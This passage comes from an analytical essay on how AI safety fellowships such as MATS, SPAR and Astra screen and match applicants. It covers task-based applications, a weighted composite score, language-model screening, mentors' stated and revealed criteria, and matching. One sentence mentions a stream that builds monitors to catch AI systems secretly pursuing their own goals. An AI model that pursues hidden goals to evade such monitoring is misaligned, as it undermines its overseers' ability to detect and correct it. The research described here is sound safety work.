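People who don't get through can still benefit. Five of those from the summer 2025 exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant considers the phase worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time. That rating comes from people who chose to take part, and it doesn't cover the larger group who did the 12-hour task and got no further. Some of that group told Nanda they enjoyed the task so much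 that they decided on a research career. He also acknowledges that the competition for places is very stressful for some people, that those with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time, and that most of the events take place in the early evening in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

He encourages applicants to use AI tools for coding, writing or anything else, because he wants to see how well they would do research with the tools they would really use, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. This policy is easier to defend than a ban, which no mentor could enforce on a take-home task. It also changes what the task measures, because AI agents can now do much of the programming that would have filled an applicant's 12 hours in 2023. The choice of problem and the judgment about whether a result is real should therefore account for more of the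 difference between applications. The essay questions of 2022 have lost more of their usefulness, since an applicant could have a language model summarize two posts or explain a known objection, and the mentor would learn little from the answer.

### What programs ask for now

MATS has since moved most of the mentor-specific work to later in the process. For winter 2027, applicants first completed a general application, which included two answers of 200 to 600 words and up to three questions for each track. MATS expected this to take a few hours, or more for people applying to several tracks. Only those who passed this stage could choose streams and answer those streams' own questions, and applicants for empirical work also had to pass a set of common assessments first. Most streams ask for short responses, though some ask for a longer research proposal. Mentors then often invite applicants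 who interest them to an interview or a work test.

In summer 2026, applicants could indicate at the first stage which streams interested them. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, one of the analyses in *MATS fellow selection*, examined whether applicants and streams were matched just as well without this. If so, MATS could make the early stream questions optional or very quick for the autumn.

Astra's strategy and governance mentors also ask for work tests or writing samples only after the initial screening. Constellation strongly recommends that all applicants link to posts or papers they have already published. Writing samples take almost no extra work, since an applicant can send the same paper to any number of mentors, but they help much less if the applicant has never had the time or occasion to write one. Astra also requires at least two references and encourages applicants to include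 someone from Constellation's network where possible. This gives applicants who already know people in that network an advantage they would not get from a work test.

At SPAR, mentors still set questions for their own projects from the start. SPAR advises applicants to answer every part, support their answers with evidence, and explain both what a solution is and why it works. Someone who proposes an experiment should describe the data they expect, how they would interpret it, and what it would contribute to AI safety. This is quite a lot to ask of someone applying to six or more part-time projects, but SPAR still encourages people to apply widely, whereas MATS told its early applicants to concentrate on a few streams. Each program's advice suits its process, since an applicant can answer a few short prompts for each of eight projects in a weekend, but could easily spend that weekend on one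 of the harder MATS questions from 2022.

### Is a tailored task worth the time?

A mentor who sets their own task sees a sample of the work they will later supervise. A résumé shows what someone did with other people's help, often on a different kind of problem, and a half-hour conversation favors people who think well aloud. A task based on the mentor's own research also helps applicants decide whether they want to do the work. Someone who spends 12 hours on an interpretability problem and finds it tedious learns this before committing a summer to similar work. Rocket and colleagues talked with applicants and scholars and reported that many find the hard questions fun and good practice, although people who gave up halfway through were less likely to be included in those conversations.

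Long tasks also cause some applicants to drop out. Some do so because they don't enjoy the work, and the mentor loses nothing. Others have a job, children or exams, and the mentor may lose somebody excellent without knowing it. Nanda tells people that they probably shouldn't apply if the task doesn't sound fun, which is good advice for the first group but doesn't help the second. A hundred applicants who follow his guidance spend at least 1,200 hours on the task in total, or about 30 working weeks, before any stipend.

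Long tasks add up quickly when several mentors set them. The summer 2024 applicant could answer questions for 13 mentors because each set took about half an hour. If all 13 had set a task as long as Nanda's, the first stage would have taken 156 hours, or almost four full-time weeks, and most people would have applied to only one or two mentors. Nanda's process is tolerable partly because so few mentors have copied it. An individual mentor has little reason to worry about this, because they benefit from a longer task while applicants do the extra work and other mentors get fewer applications.

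Mentors can reuse work that applicants did for other mentors. They can read what applicants wrote for other streams, as MATS allowed in 2025, and they can recruit from each other's trials, as Conmy does from Nanda's sprint. Both work best between mentors with similar interests, because a mentor in AI policy would learn little from even an excellent interpretability project.

A program can also save the long tasks for people who have passed an earlier stage, as MATS and one side of Astra do now. Most applicants then avoid the work, and mentors have less to read. But this can exclude the people Nanda is trying to find, who have little on their résumés and would have done well on the task. How many of them a program excludes depends on what its first stage measures. An applicant with no publications can still do well on a reasoning test or a coding assessment, but would probably not pass a first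 stage based mainly on past achievements.

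## What is left for mentors to decide after central screening?

Before summer 2026, MATS left most of the reviewing to its streams. It told applicants for the winter 2026 cohort that streams did not follow a standard process, so those who heard nothing about an interview might still be under consideration. The last cohort before summer 2026 also had a partial central review. That review rated applicants' independence as researchers, publications, technical ability and motivation to work on AI safety, according to *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, an analysis in *MATS fellow selection*.

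For summer 2026, MATS ran two stages of central screening before mentors reviewed applications. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation and chose tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In the second, language models graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which attracted three-quarters of all applicants, MATS combined the grades into a composite score and mostly used that to decide who could apply to streams. Mentors then reviewed their own applicants and listed those they would accept, in order of preference. Applicants on a stream's list were "ranked" by that stream but did not yet have an offer.

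*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Other analyses in the set report that as many as 1,059 applicants reached mentors, apparently because they count everyone with a stream application on file. On either count, the central stages removed between half and two-thirds of the applicants. Only one in six to eight of the rest got an offer, so most of the narrowing still happened after mentors took over.

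### The composite score

*Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for empirical applicants:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding these up, MATS adjusted the research skills grade for relevance. It kept the full grade if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they were interested in, and multiplied the grade by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area or by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Composite scores run from 0 to 4.

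A hypothetical applicant scores 3 out of 4 for research skills, but in an adjacent area, so the multiplier reduces this to 2.55. The applicant also scores 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Technical execution is then (0.50 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.20 × 4) = 2.70, and the composite is (0.50 × 2.55) + (0.35 × 2.70) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.67. The average among empirical applicants who reached mentors was 2.46, so this applicant would have had a good chance of reaching them.

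Mathematics has very little effect on the result because it counts for only 7% of the composite (a fifth of technical execution, which counts for 35%). If the applicant had scored 0 in mathematics instead of 4, the composite would have dropped by 0.28, to 2.39. The relevance of their research matters more, since moving the same research from a directly relevant area to a distant one would lower the composite by 0.60.

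MATS chose the weights by judgment. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* uses 480 applicants with complete grades to calculate what the weights would have been if MATS had fitted them to mentors' rankings. Mathematics would have carried 23% of the total, over three times its actual weight. Research skills would have risen from 50% to 57%, and soft skills would have fallen from 15% to 5%. Machine-learning engineering would have fallen from 17.5% to zero, possibly because it overlaps with the other technical grades.

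Streams had ranked only 65 of those 480 people, so the fitted weights are rough. They predicted rankings only slightly better than MATS's weights did, and weighting all five grades equally worked as well as MATS's formula. The exact weights therefore probably made little difference for most applicants. They matter more for someone who is outstanding in one area and weak in others, such as a mathematician who has never trained a model. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that stream families disagree about how much to value such a person, so any single formula is a compromise between them.

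### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

The analyses measure this with AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom some stream ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. The AUC would be 0.5 if the score were no better than chance, and 1 if every ranked applicant scored higher than every unranked one.

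Across all 1,683 empirical applicants, *A1* reports an AUC of 0.82. Among the 791 who reached mentors, it was 0.68.

The 0.82 is inflated because MATS used the score to decide whom mentors would see. The other 892 applicants never got to mentors, mostly because their scores were too low, so no stream could rank them. Each of them counts in the score's favor, whatever a mentor would have thought of them. They make up 58% of the unranked applicants. The two AUCs imply that a ranked applicant outscored one of these 892 people about 93% of the time, but outscored an unranked applicant whom mentors did see only 68% of the time.

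The AUC of 0.68 is the fairer measure, though it may slightly understate how well the score predicts mentors' choices. Once the weakest applicants are screened out, those who remain have more similar scores and are harder to separate by any score. If mentors had reviewed everybody, the AUC would probably have been somewhere between the two figures. Even so, among the applicants mentors considered, their choices went against the score in nearly a third of these comparisons.

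*B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* sorts 575 of the empirical applicants who reached mentors into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 38% of the top group and 35% of the next one. The rates are much less regular further down, at 19% for the lowest group, 7% for the second lowest, 30% for the third lowest and 2% for the fourth lowest.

The lowest three groups in the table contained 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked. This contradicts the text of *B6*, which describes a strong floor below which streams essentially never rank anyone and suggests cutting the bottom 30% to 40% before mentors see them. *MATS fellow selection* repeats the suggestion among its main recommendations. A floor at 30% would have removed about a quarter of the applicants mentors wanted. Some of those 32 had probably reached mentors by a special route, and a new rule could make exceptions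 for such people.

Mentors also had information that the composite score left out. The megastream gave applicants its own five-hour research engineering test. Among the 87 who completed it, *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation with the score of only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which makes any relationship hard to detect, and the margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26. The result is therefore a reason to doubt the score, but not enough to reject it.

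A larger group of applicants, 393 in all, took a "research taste" test, which asked them to evaluate a fictional line of research. Each stream could choose whether to use it. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the test predicted rankings about as well as the composite did, although the two scores were almost uncorrelated. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Another 24 applicants were caught misusing AI tools on the test. They scored as high as the top group, but streams ranked only three of them.

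The test and the composite are unrelated and each predicts something, so they should predict better together. *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67 for people who had taken the test, though an improvement of that size could be due to chance. None of the other information MATS had collected, such as coding scores or experience in AI safety, added more.

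### A recommendation for every applicant and stream

MATS also gave mentors advice about individual applicants in summer 2026. A language model compared each application with a description of the stream and marked it "strong advance", "lean advance", "lean reject" or "strong reject". Mentors could see these marks and were free to ignore them. *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the marks with the decisions of 46 streams, leaving out Nanda's. Each applicant counts once for every stream they applied to.

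| Recommendation | Applicant–stream pairs | Ranked by that stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean or strong reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |
| All | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

When both kinds of "advance" are counted as recommendations, streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants the model recommended to them, compared with 2.8% of all their applicants. The recommendation therefore gave mentors almost no information, because the model recommended 91% of applicant-stream pairs. There were only 257 rankings, so even if every ranked pair had been among the model's 8,340 recommendations, the rate would have been 3.1%.

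*A7* also reports that the model had recommended 98% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank, and concludes that the model works well as a first filter. A filter that recommended 91% of pairs at random would have included about 91% of those applicants.

"Strong advance" was more informative. Streams ranked applicants with this mark at about twice the average rate, and the 23% of pairs that had it accounted for 47% of all rankings. A mentor who read only those applications would have skipped more than three-quarters of the reading, but would typically have missed about half of the people they ended up choosing. The mark may be less useful than these figures suggest, because mentors could see it and may have read those applications more generously.

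The model's rejections were fairly safe to follow. All six mistakes were in three streams, and mentors in the other 43 ranked nobody the model had rejected. But following every rejection would have cut mentors' reading by only 9%.

After both central stages, a stream still had about 200 applications on average and ranked five or six people. The composite had removed many of the weaker applicants and the recommendations had flagged a few more, but mentors still made nearly all the fine distinctions among the remaining applicants.

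### Routes around the cut-off

Some applicants reached mentors without clearing the composite cut-off. MATS advanced 14 because their coding test scores were in the top 10%, and another 133 because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Of the 133, 15 were recommended only for Nanda's stream, which runs its own selection process, so the other 118 are the better test of this route.

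*A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of the 14 people with high coding scores (36%) and 13 of the 118 (11%). Streams ranked 19% of all empirical applicants who reached mentors.

*A4* relies on a poor comparison when it calls the coding route a clear success because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. Their average composite was 0.06 out of 4, and nobody with a real score that low should have cleared the cut-off, so their scores were probably missing from the data. The 14 people with high coding scores had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached mentors. They can't have missed the cut-off by much, so it isn't surprising that mentors liked some of them. With so few people, the true success rate of this route could be from 16% to 61%.

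Streams tested, interviewed or ranked 45% of the 118 applicants with stream recommendations, close to the 50% for empirical applicants overall. Mentors evidently found them worth a closer look, but ranked them at little more than half the usual rate. Their lower placement by the composite was therefore right on average, but wrong for 13 people whom a mentor wanted.

The cut-off also let more people through than the summaries suggest. The table in *A1* shows that about 260 applicants in the bottom three-fifths of the empirical pool, or roughly one in four, reached mentors, though *A1* says such applicants essentially never did. The special routes can't account for all of them, and many probably got through by applying to a second track, such as theory. Streams ranked 22 of the 260.

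### The winter 2027 process

MATS has since changed what applicants do before mentors see them. In the autumn 2026 round, people first applied to tracks, and those who advanced took central tests and applied to streams at the same time. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an account by one person who got in that autumn, who had published research in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine learning experience on their résumé. They had about a week to take a coding test and a research taste test and answer 14 questions for nine streams. The answers came to about 4,500 words and took 20 to 25 hours.

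The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range other people reported online. Eight streams turned them down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, invited them to a 25-minute interview and accepted them a few days later. The applicant came away from the interview thinking their essay was the main reason for the invitation. This is only one case, and the applicant was guessing at the mentors' reasons, but a stream that liked their answer accepted them despite a mediocre test score.

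For winter 2027, MATS separated the tests from the stream applications, so empirical applicants had to pass the common assessments before they could choose streams. The assessments cover research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. The general application also includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants rank their chosen streams, mentors rank applicants in October and early November, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to decide offers.

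This order spares people who fail the assessments from spending 20 hours on essays that no mentor will read. But it would have been riskier for the autumn applicant, whose low coding score might have ended the application before OpenAI's mentors saw the essay.

The assessments should help people with short résumés, whom a screen based on past work tends to exclude. In the summer, rubric grades for past work decided most cases, and a research taste test came later, if at all. MATS's application page does not mention whether language models still grade any part of the application. Applicants may not use language models to write any of it unless a particular test or form allows it.

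### What mentors gain and lose

Central screening gives mentors fewer applications to read. Applicants who reached mentors in summer 2026 applied to between eight and nine streams each. If all 2,203 applicants had done the same, the average stream would have received over 400 applications instead of about 200. At ten minutes per application, screening saved the average stream about 35 hours. Mentors can also assume that most of the applicants they see meet a common minimum standard, so they can spend their time on questions about their own research.

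Language models make this kind of screening very cheap. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, describe a similar system for a summer research program at Purdue University. A model graded about 1,200 personal statements overnight for $25, and the coordinator then reviewed the results in about four hours. Recruiting human graders and reconciling their scores used to take weeks.

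The Purdue results also suggest a risk in using such scores as a cut-off, because the grades were least consistent for the people a cut-off is most likely to exclude. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three models, which agreed to within about 2 points out of 18 on strong statements but differed by 4 or more on weak ones. Some of the disagreement came from an older model that was too lenient with weak applicants, so newer models may agree more. At Purdue, the coordinator could check every grade against a quotation from the applicant's statement and made all the decisions. Nobody has systematically compared those grades with human ones, so the study is better evidence that the method saves time than that it picks the right people.

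Under central screening, mentors mainly lose applicants whom only one of them would have wanted. When each stream does its own review, an applicant whom one mentor underrates can still impress another, but a central score applies to every stream. Suppose any one review has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain good applicant. If eight streams review the applicant independently, the chance that all eight reject them is less than 1 in 10,000. If the applicant must first pass a central review, the chance of rejection from all eight is at least 30%. The true gap is smaller because real mentors read the same résumé and share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent.

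*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many employers and applicants, where employers can estimate each applicant's true value only with some error. If all the employers use one shared estimate, some good applicants are rejected everywhere and some weak ones are hired. If each employer makes its own estimate, an applicant is hired when the highest of those estimates is high enough. With many employers, and as long as extreme errors are rare enough, the highest estimate sorts applicants almost perfectly, even if every single estimate is poor.

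Applicants may not prefer this arrangement. Under a shared estimate, those who get in tend to get their first choice, because everybody wants the same people. Sending more applications also helps much less, which is fairer to people who have time for only a few.

The model assumes that all employers want the same qualities, which is untrue of MATS's mentors. Peng and Garg leave differing tastes to future work, but they expect a shared evaluation to do more harm in that case, because it would give less weight to strengths that only one employer values. MATS also combines the two systems, with one shared evaluation followed by many separate ones. Mentors can correct the score's mistakes about applicants who passed the shared evaluation, but not about those rejected at that stage.

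There is evidence that shared screening makes rejections pile up on the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. An applicant would have had to apply for 25 jobs to get the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation where everyone applied for every job, each person got at least one favorable recommendation, which was possible because most employers had their own version of the algorithm. Empirical applicants to MATS, however, all faced the same formula, so applying to more streams could not help them if their composite score was too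 low.

Central screening is probably still worth it for most MATS mentors. They read half as many applications, keep the final choice and lose few people they would have ranked. It is likely to work least well for mentors with unusual tastes, who have the least reason to trust a common score, and for applicants whose strengths are outside the score's main categories. Streams ranked 13 people from the stream-recommendation route, so the composite does exclude some applicants whom mentors want. We can't estimate how many from these 13, because a language model had picked them out as promising and the rest of the rejected pool is presumably weaker.

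MATS could find out by sending mentors a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise cut, without telling them which applicants those were. A 5% sample of the 892 empirical applicants cut in summer 2026 would have been about 45 people. If they had applied to as many streams as everyone else, mentors would have had about eight more applications to read per stream.

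## How do mentors' criteria differ?

MATS tells applicants that mentors look for evidence that someone can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. Few mentors would disagree, so this doesn't help an applicant choose between streams. The mentors' own descriptions differ much more. The differences could be called "taste", which covers three separate things: which research a mentor thinks is worth doing, which abilities that research needs, and which working style the mentor likes to supervise.

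Nanda's 2025 instructions to applicants show how a mentor's views about research can differ from his judgments of ability. He had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering AI models and preferred to study their general properties or put interpretability to practical use. He was open to any application that showed strong research skill, but more excited by those that matched his interests. An applicant who prepared by reading his older papers could therefore do excellent work on a problem he no longer cared much about. Working style is a separate criterion, since an applicant who shares a mentor's interests and has the right skills may still hate posting an update every day.

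### What mentors ask for

MATS publishes a description of each stream, in which mentors explain whom they want. In summer 2026, mentors in several theoretical streams wanted people who were good at mathematics, but for different reasons.

Abram Demski studies when one agent can justifiably trust another. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, his scholars must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility theory. He would also like them to know a specialized theory of how an agent should make decisions and another of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. He describes a scholar's fit as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill.

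The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a mathematical way to explain what neural networks do. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, it wanted scholars with "mathematical maturity" and the background of a strong mathematics undergraduate at a top-20 university. They also had to be able to work without a formal problem statement, because ARC's researchers spend much of their time working out how to state a problem. Richard Ngo's stream, on how groups of agents can act as one, also mostly suits people with strong mathematical backgrounds. But his main criterion, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, is clarity of reasoning.

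The empirical mentors put more emphasis on getting experiments done. Arthur Conmy tests whether interpretability methods are useful for safety. On MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, he calls fast execution highly important. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but he enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer one than to teach speed from scratch. Nanda similarly thinks he can lend scholars his research judgment, which takes a long time to learn, because feedback is slow, but very little time to use.

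Neev Parikh, who works on evaluating models' capabilities, wants to give scholars less direction. According to MATS's *Neev Parikh* page, he looks for people who have a strong background in AI research and can make progress every week with little intervention. Anyone who wants to take on one of his less defined ideas should also be able to write a proposal with realistic milestones.

Alan Cooney's stream does experiments in AI control. According to MATS's *Alan Cooney* page, applicants need an existing interest in AI safety and programming experience in Python or something similar, though only some projects require strong Python. Research experience and familiarity with the control literature and its software tools also help. Cooney is unusual in saying who would be a bad fit, namely people mainly interested in conceptual research.

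Marius Hobbhahn gives the most detail about working style. His scholars build monitors that use only an AI system's visible behavior to try to catch it secretly pursuing its own goals. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, he will supervise no other work, a lot of the early work is building datasets, and scholars should expect to spend 80% of their time on hands-on experiments. He prefers them to have no side projects, and reports that people have called the stream "intense, but in a good way". MATS's *Apollo Research* page lists "relentlessly fast empirical iteration" among the criteria for another stream at Apollo Research, the organization he runs.

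### One applicant, six streams

A hypothetical applicant has just finished a mathematics degree at a top university. They write proofs easily and know some probability and expected utility theory, but have never studied philosophy. They have followed AI safety for a year. Their Python is competent but slow, and they have trained a few small neural networks from tutorials. Their only research was a thesis on a precisely stated problem that their supervisor chose.

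| Stream | In the applicant's favor | Against | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Mathematics, some machine learning | Has only worked on well-defined problems | Good |
| Demski | Meets every essential requirement | Little philosophy | Fair |
| Cooney | Interest in safety, basic Python | No AI research, new to control | Fair |
| Conmy | Could rely on his direction | Slow at experiments | Poor |
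| Parikh | Little | No AI research, used to close guidance | Poor |
| Hobbhahn | Possibly enthusiasm for the project | Little sign of enjoying hands-on work | Poor |

These are guesses from short descriptions, and a good work sample could change several of them. But the applicant would be sensible to put most of their effort into ARC's application, because they meet ARC's essential requirements and most people don't. They also meet all of Cooney's, but so would hundreds of other empirical applicants, so the optional items probably decide who gets a place.

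### Multiplying two skills

Demski's formula penalizes this applicant more than a sum would. Suppose they score 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy, and a rival scores 5 for both. Adding the scores would put the applicant ahead 11 to 10, but multiplying them, as Demski does, puts the rival ahead 25 to 18.

Multiplying the scores also changes what the applicant should work on. One more point in philosophy would raise the product by 9, while one more in mathematics would raise it by only 2. If the scores were added, a point in either subject would raise the total by the same amount.

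Multiplying makes sense if each skill is of little use without the other. Demski expects a mathematician with no philosophy to struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting, and a philosopher with almost no mathematics to struggle to produce or check proofs. The composite score, by contrast, adds its grades, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

Demski doesn't apply the formula strictly, though. Under the formula, a zero for either skill would rule an applicant out, but he says that someone excellent at one and lacking the other "could be an OK fit". That statement is also hard to reconcile with his list of essentials, which includes writing proofs. A philosopher who can't write proofs and took the list literally wouldn't apply, even though Demski might have considered them.

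The formula may matter less when scholars can help each other. A mathematician who scores 9 and 2 and a philosopher who scores 2 and 9 could do better together than two people who score 5 on both, provided they can understand each other. According to MATS, Demski's stream has a two-hour group meeting every week, so its scholars could help each other in this way. A mentor with only one place has more reason to prefer someone balanced.

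### What mentors choose in practice

The preferences mentors state may differ from those their choices show, which economists call "revealed" preferences. *A6*, the analysis of stream families in *MATS fellow selection*, estimates revealed preferences for three families of streams that took empirical applicants in summer 2026: interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations, and AI control and oversight. Two other families had only four ranked applicants each, too few for a useful estimate. The analysis does not cover purely theoretical streams or Nanda's stream.

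For each family, a logistic regression estimated how applicants' grades affected the odds that at least one stream in the family ranked them. It included everyone who had applied to at least one of those streams. It used the five rubric grades behind the composite score, with research skills adjusted for relevance.

| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
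| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked by the family | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |
| *Coefficients:* | | | |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

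These are standardized coefficients. Each one compares two applicants whose grades differ by one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the grades are) in one area and are the same in the other four. Raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of being ranked change. For mathematics in interpretability, *e*^1.16 is about 3.2, so an applicant with a 7% chance of being ranked would have a 19% chance if their mathematics grade were one standard deviation higher. For soft skills in capability evaluations, *e*^−0.43 is about 0.65, which would lower a 9% chance to 6%.

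Streams ranked only 41 to 60 applicants in each family, and the regressions leave out roughly half of applicants because their grades were incomplete. If streams ranked applicants with complete grades at the usual rate, each regression includes only about 20 to 30 people whom mentors wanted. The margin of error on each coefficient is therefore about ±0.4, and probably more because the grades overlap.

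The two large interpretability coefficients are well outside that margin. The soft skills coefficients for the other two families and the software engineering coefficient for control are only just outside it, and most of the others could easily be zero. The evidence that the families differ from each other is stronger. For example, capability evaluations and control differ by 0.89 on soft skills, which is harder to attribute to chance.

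The text of *A6* describes the mathematics coefficient for control streams as strongly negative, but the table gives +0.15, which is slightly positive and may well be zero. The table is more likely to be right. The summary in *Part A* mentions a "foundational" family that values machine-learning engineering, but *A6* has no coefficients for that family, so the author probably regrouped the streams without updating all of the text. An applicant with a strong mathematics background has no reason to avoid control streams because of the description in *A6*.

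The negative coefficient for soft skills probably doesn't mean that mentors in capability evaluations dislike people who communicate and organize themselves well. Parikh explicitly wants self-motivated scholars, and most people would call self-motivation a soft skill. The author suggests that the grade may mean different things to different streams, and warns that negative coefficients often appear when a regression can't separate overlapping factors. The composite cut-off makes that problem worse. An applicant with weak research skills could pass it with strong soft skills, so among those who passed, a high grade in one area tends to go with a lower grade in another.

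### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Cooney asks for Python skills, which fits the software engineering coefficient for control streams. Conmy emphasizes fast execution, which seems at odds with the interpretability results, where mathematics and research skills matter far more than either kind of engineering. But he runs only one of several streams in that area, and none of the five grades measures speed, which a résumé can leave out even when it shows that someone has built software.

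A requirement can also be essential and still have a small coefficient. If everyone who applies to a stream can program in Python, Python skill can't account for why the mentor ranked some of them and not others. MATS says its empirical track is for people who mainly use machine-learning engineering, yet the grade for that skill has a modest coefficient in all three families. Most people without the skill had probably applied elsewhere or failed the central screening. The coefficients are therefore a poor guide to which skills an applicant can do without, though they are somewhat more useful for judging what might make someone stand out among people who already meet the requirements.

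The grades also explain some families' choices much better than others'. The AUC, which the previous section used to measure how well the composite predicts choices, was 0.84 for interpretability, 0.75 for control and 0.67 for capability evaluations. These figures are probably too high, since *A6* mentions no test on applicants outside the regressions. In capability evaluations, mentors may have relied on things the grades leave out, or mentors in the 11 streams may have wanted such different people that their preferences canceled out. Individual streams did vary. In *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's ordering of applicants and their composite scores ranged from −0.60 to +0.88.

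### Does the work require it?

Some criteria follow directly from the research. A scholar has to understand proofs to check Demski's theorems, and be able to program to run Cooney's experiments. Interpretability mentors may value mathematics highly for the same reason, since much of the field uses linear algebra to study what happens inside a network. But they could also trust it as a sign of general ability, perhaps because many of them studied it.

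Other criteria depend on what the mentor contributes. Conmy can accept weak judgment about next steps because he likes to supply that judgment himself. According to MATS's description of the stream, a biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered strategic direction but would not debug code, so that mentor needs someone who can handle the technical work alone. These preferences are personal, but they are still good reasons to choose one applicant over another, and a program that imposed the same criteria on both mentors would make worse matches.

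ARC asks for applicants who might be interested in joining full-time by September 2027. This is reasonable for a small organization that uses the program to find staff, but it is unrelated to how well someone would do in a summer project. A good researcher who already plans to start a PhD may lose out.

ARC also changed its list between cohorts. In summer, the ability to work without a formal problem statement was essential. On MATS's autumn *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page it was only preferred, while good technical communication and an interest in ARC's wider agenda had become essential. ARC was still working on the same agenda, so the research alone doesn't explain the change. Its mentors may have learned something about what makes a scholar successful, or they may have thought harder about the wording. In both cases, applicants have reason not to read too much into whether a criterion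 is listed as essential or preferred.

It is harder to tell whether a preference is just a habit. Hobbhahn's dislike of side projects could be a habit, although he told autumn applicants that he thinks people learn the most by concentrating on a single project. MATS could check this by comparing his scholars with those in similar streams that allow side projects, but the groups would be small and differ in other ways.

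A better test would be to give the same applications to several mentors with nearly identical agendas. If they looked for different abilities, their research could not explain the difference, though how they supervise might. MATS could also track mentors who change their research topic. Criteria that the work requires should change with the topic, while criteria that mentors use out of habit would probably stay the same.

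Scholars' results would be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to collect. If interpretability mentors rarely take anyone weak in mathematics, nobody finds out how such people would have done. A mentor who overvalues speed when choosing scholars may also overvalue it when rating them, so reviewers who didn't know the scholars would have to assess the finished research. As of May 2026, the summer cohort had no mentor ratings yet because the program had barely begun.

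This is a reason for caution about a recommendation in *MATS fellow selection* to show reviewers an advisory score tailored to their family of streams. Such a score would help mentors find people with the abilities their research needs, and would suit specialists better than the composite does. But a score based on mentors' past choices would also repeat their habits. If interpretability mentors have been overrating mathematics, the score would also give it too much weight, and mentors who saw their preference confirmed would have even less reason to question it.

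## How are applicants and mentors matched?

Until recently, MATS filled its places in rounds. For summer 2024, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list of the applicants they wanted after finishing their interviews. Staff invited as many people from the top of the list as the mentor had places for, and moved down it whenever somebody declined. An applicant on several lists could get several offers, which is how the applicant who spent 31 hours on the process got five.

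An applicant with five offers has to turn down at least four. Those mentors then ask somebody else, who may have already joined another stream. An applicant who is second on their favorite mentor's list may get an earlier offer from a mentor they like less. They can accept it and miss the place they prefer if it opens up, or wait and risk ending up with nothing. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) describes the same dilemma for students on college waiting lists.

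SPAR told applicants for spring 2026 that mentors review applications on a rolling basis, so applying early helps. Leaving so much to individual mentors can cause confusion. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes being interviewed by two SPAR mentors and then being rejected from every project by email. Both mentors got in touch, surprised by the rejections, and had apparently misunderstood how selection worked. yeedrag got a place after contacting Kairos, the organization that runs SPAR.

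For winter 2027, MATS uses rankings from both applicants and mentors, so an applicant whom several streams want gets only one offer. The summer 2026 process was partly like this. Applicants submitted ranked lists, but MATS still kept a waiting list, which had 63 people according to *MATS fellow selection*.

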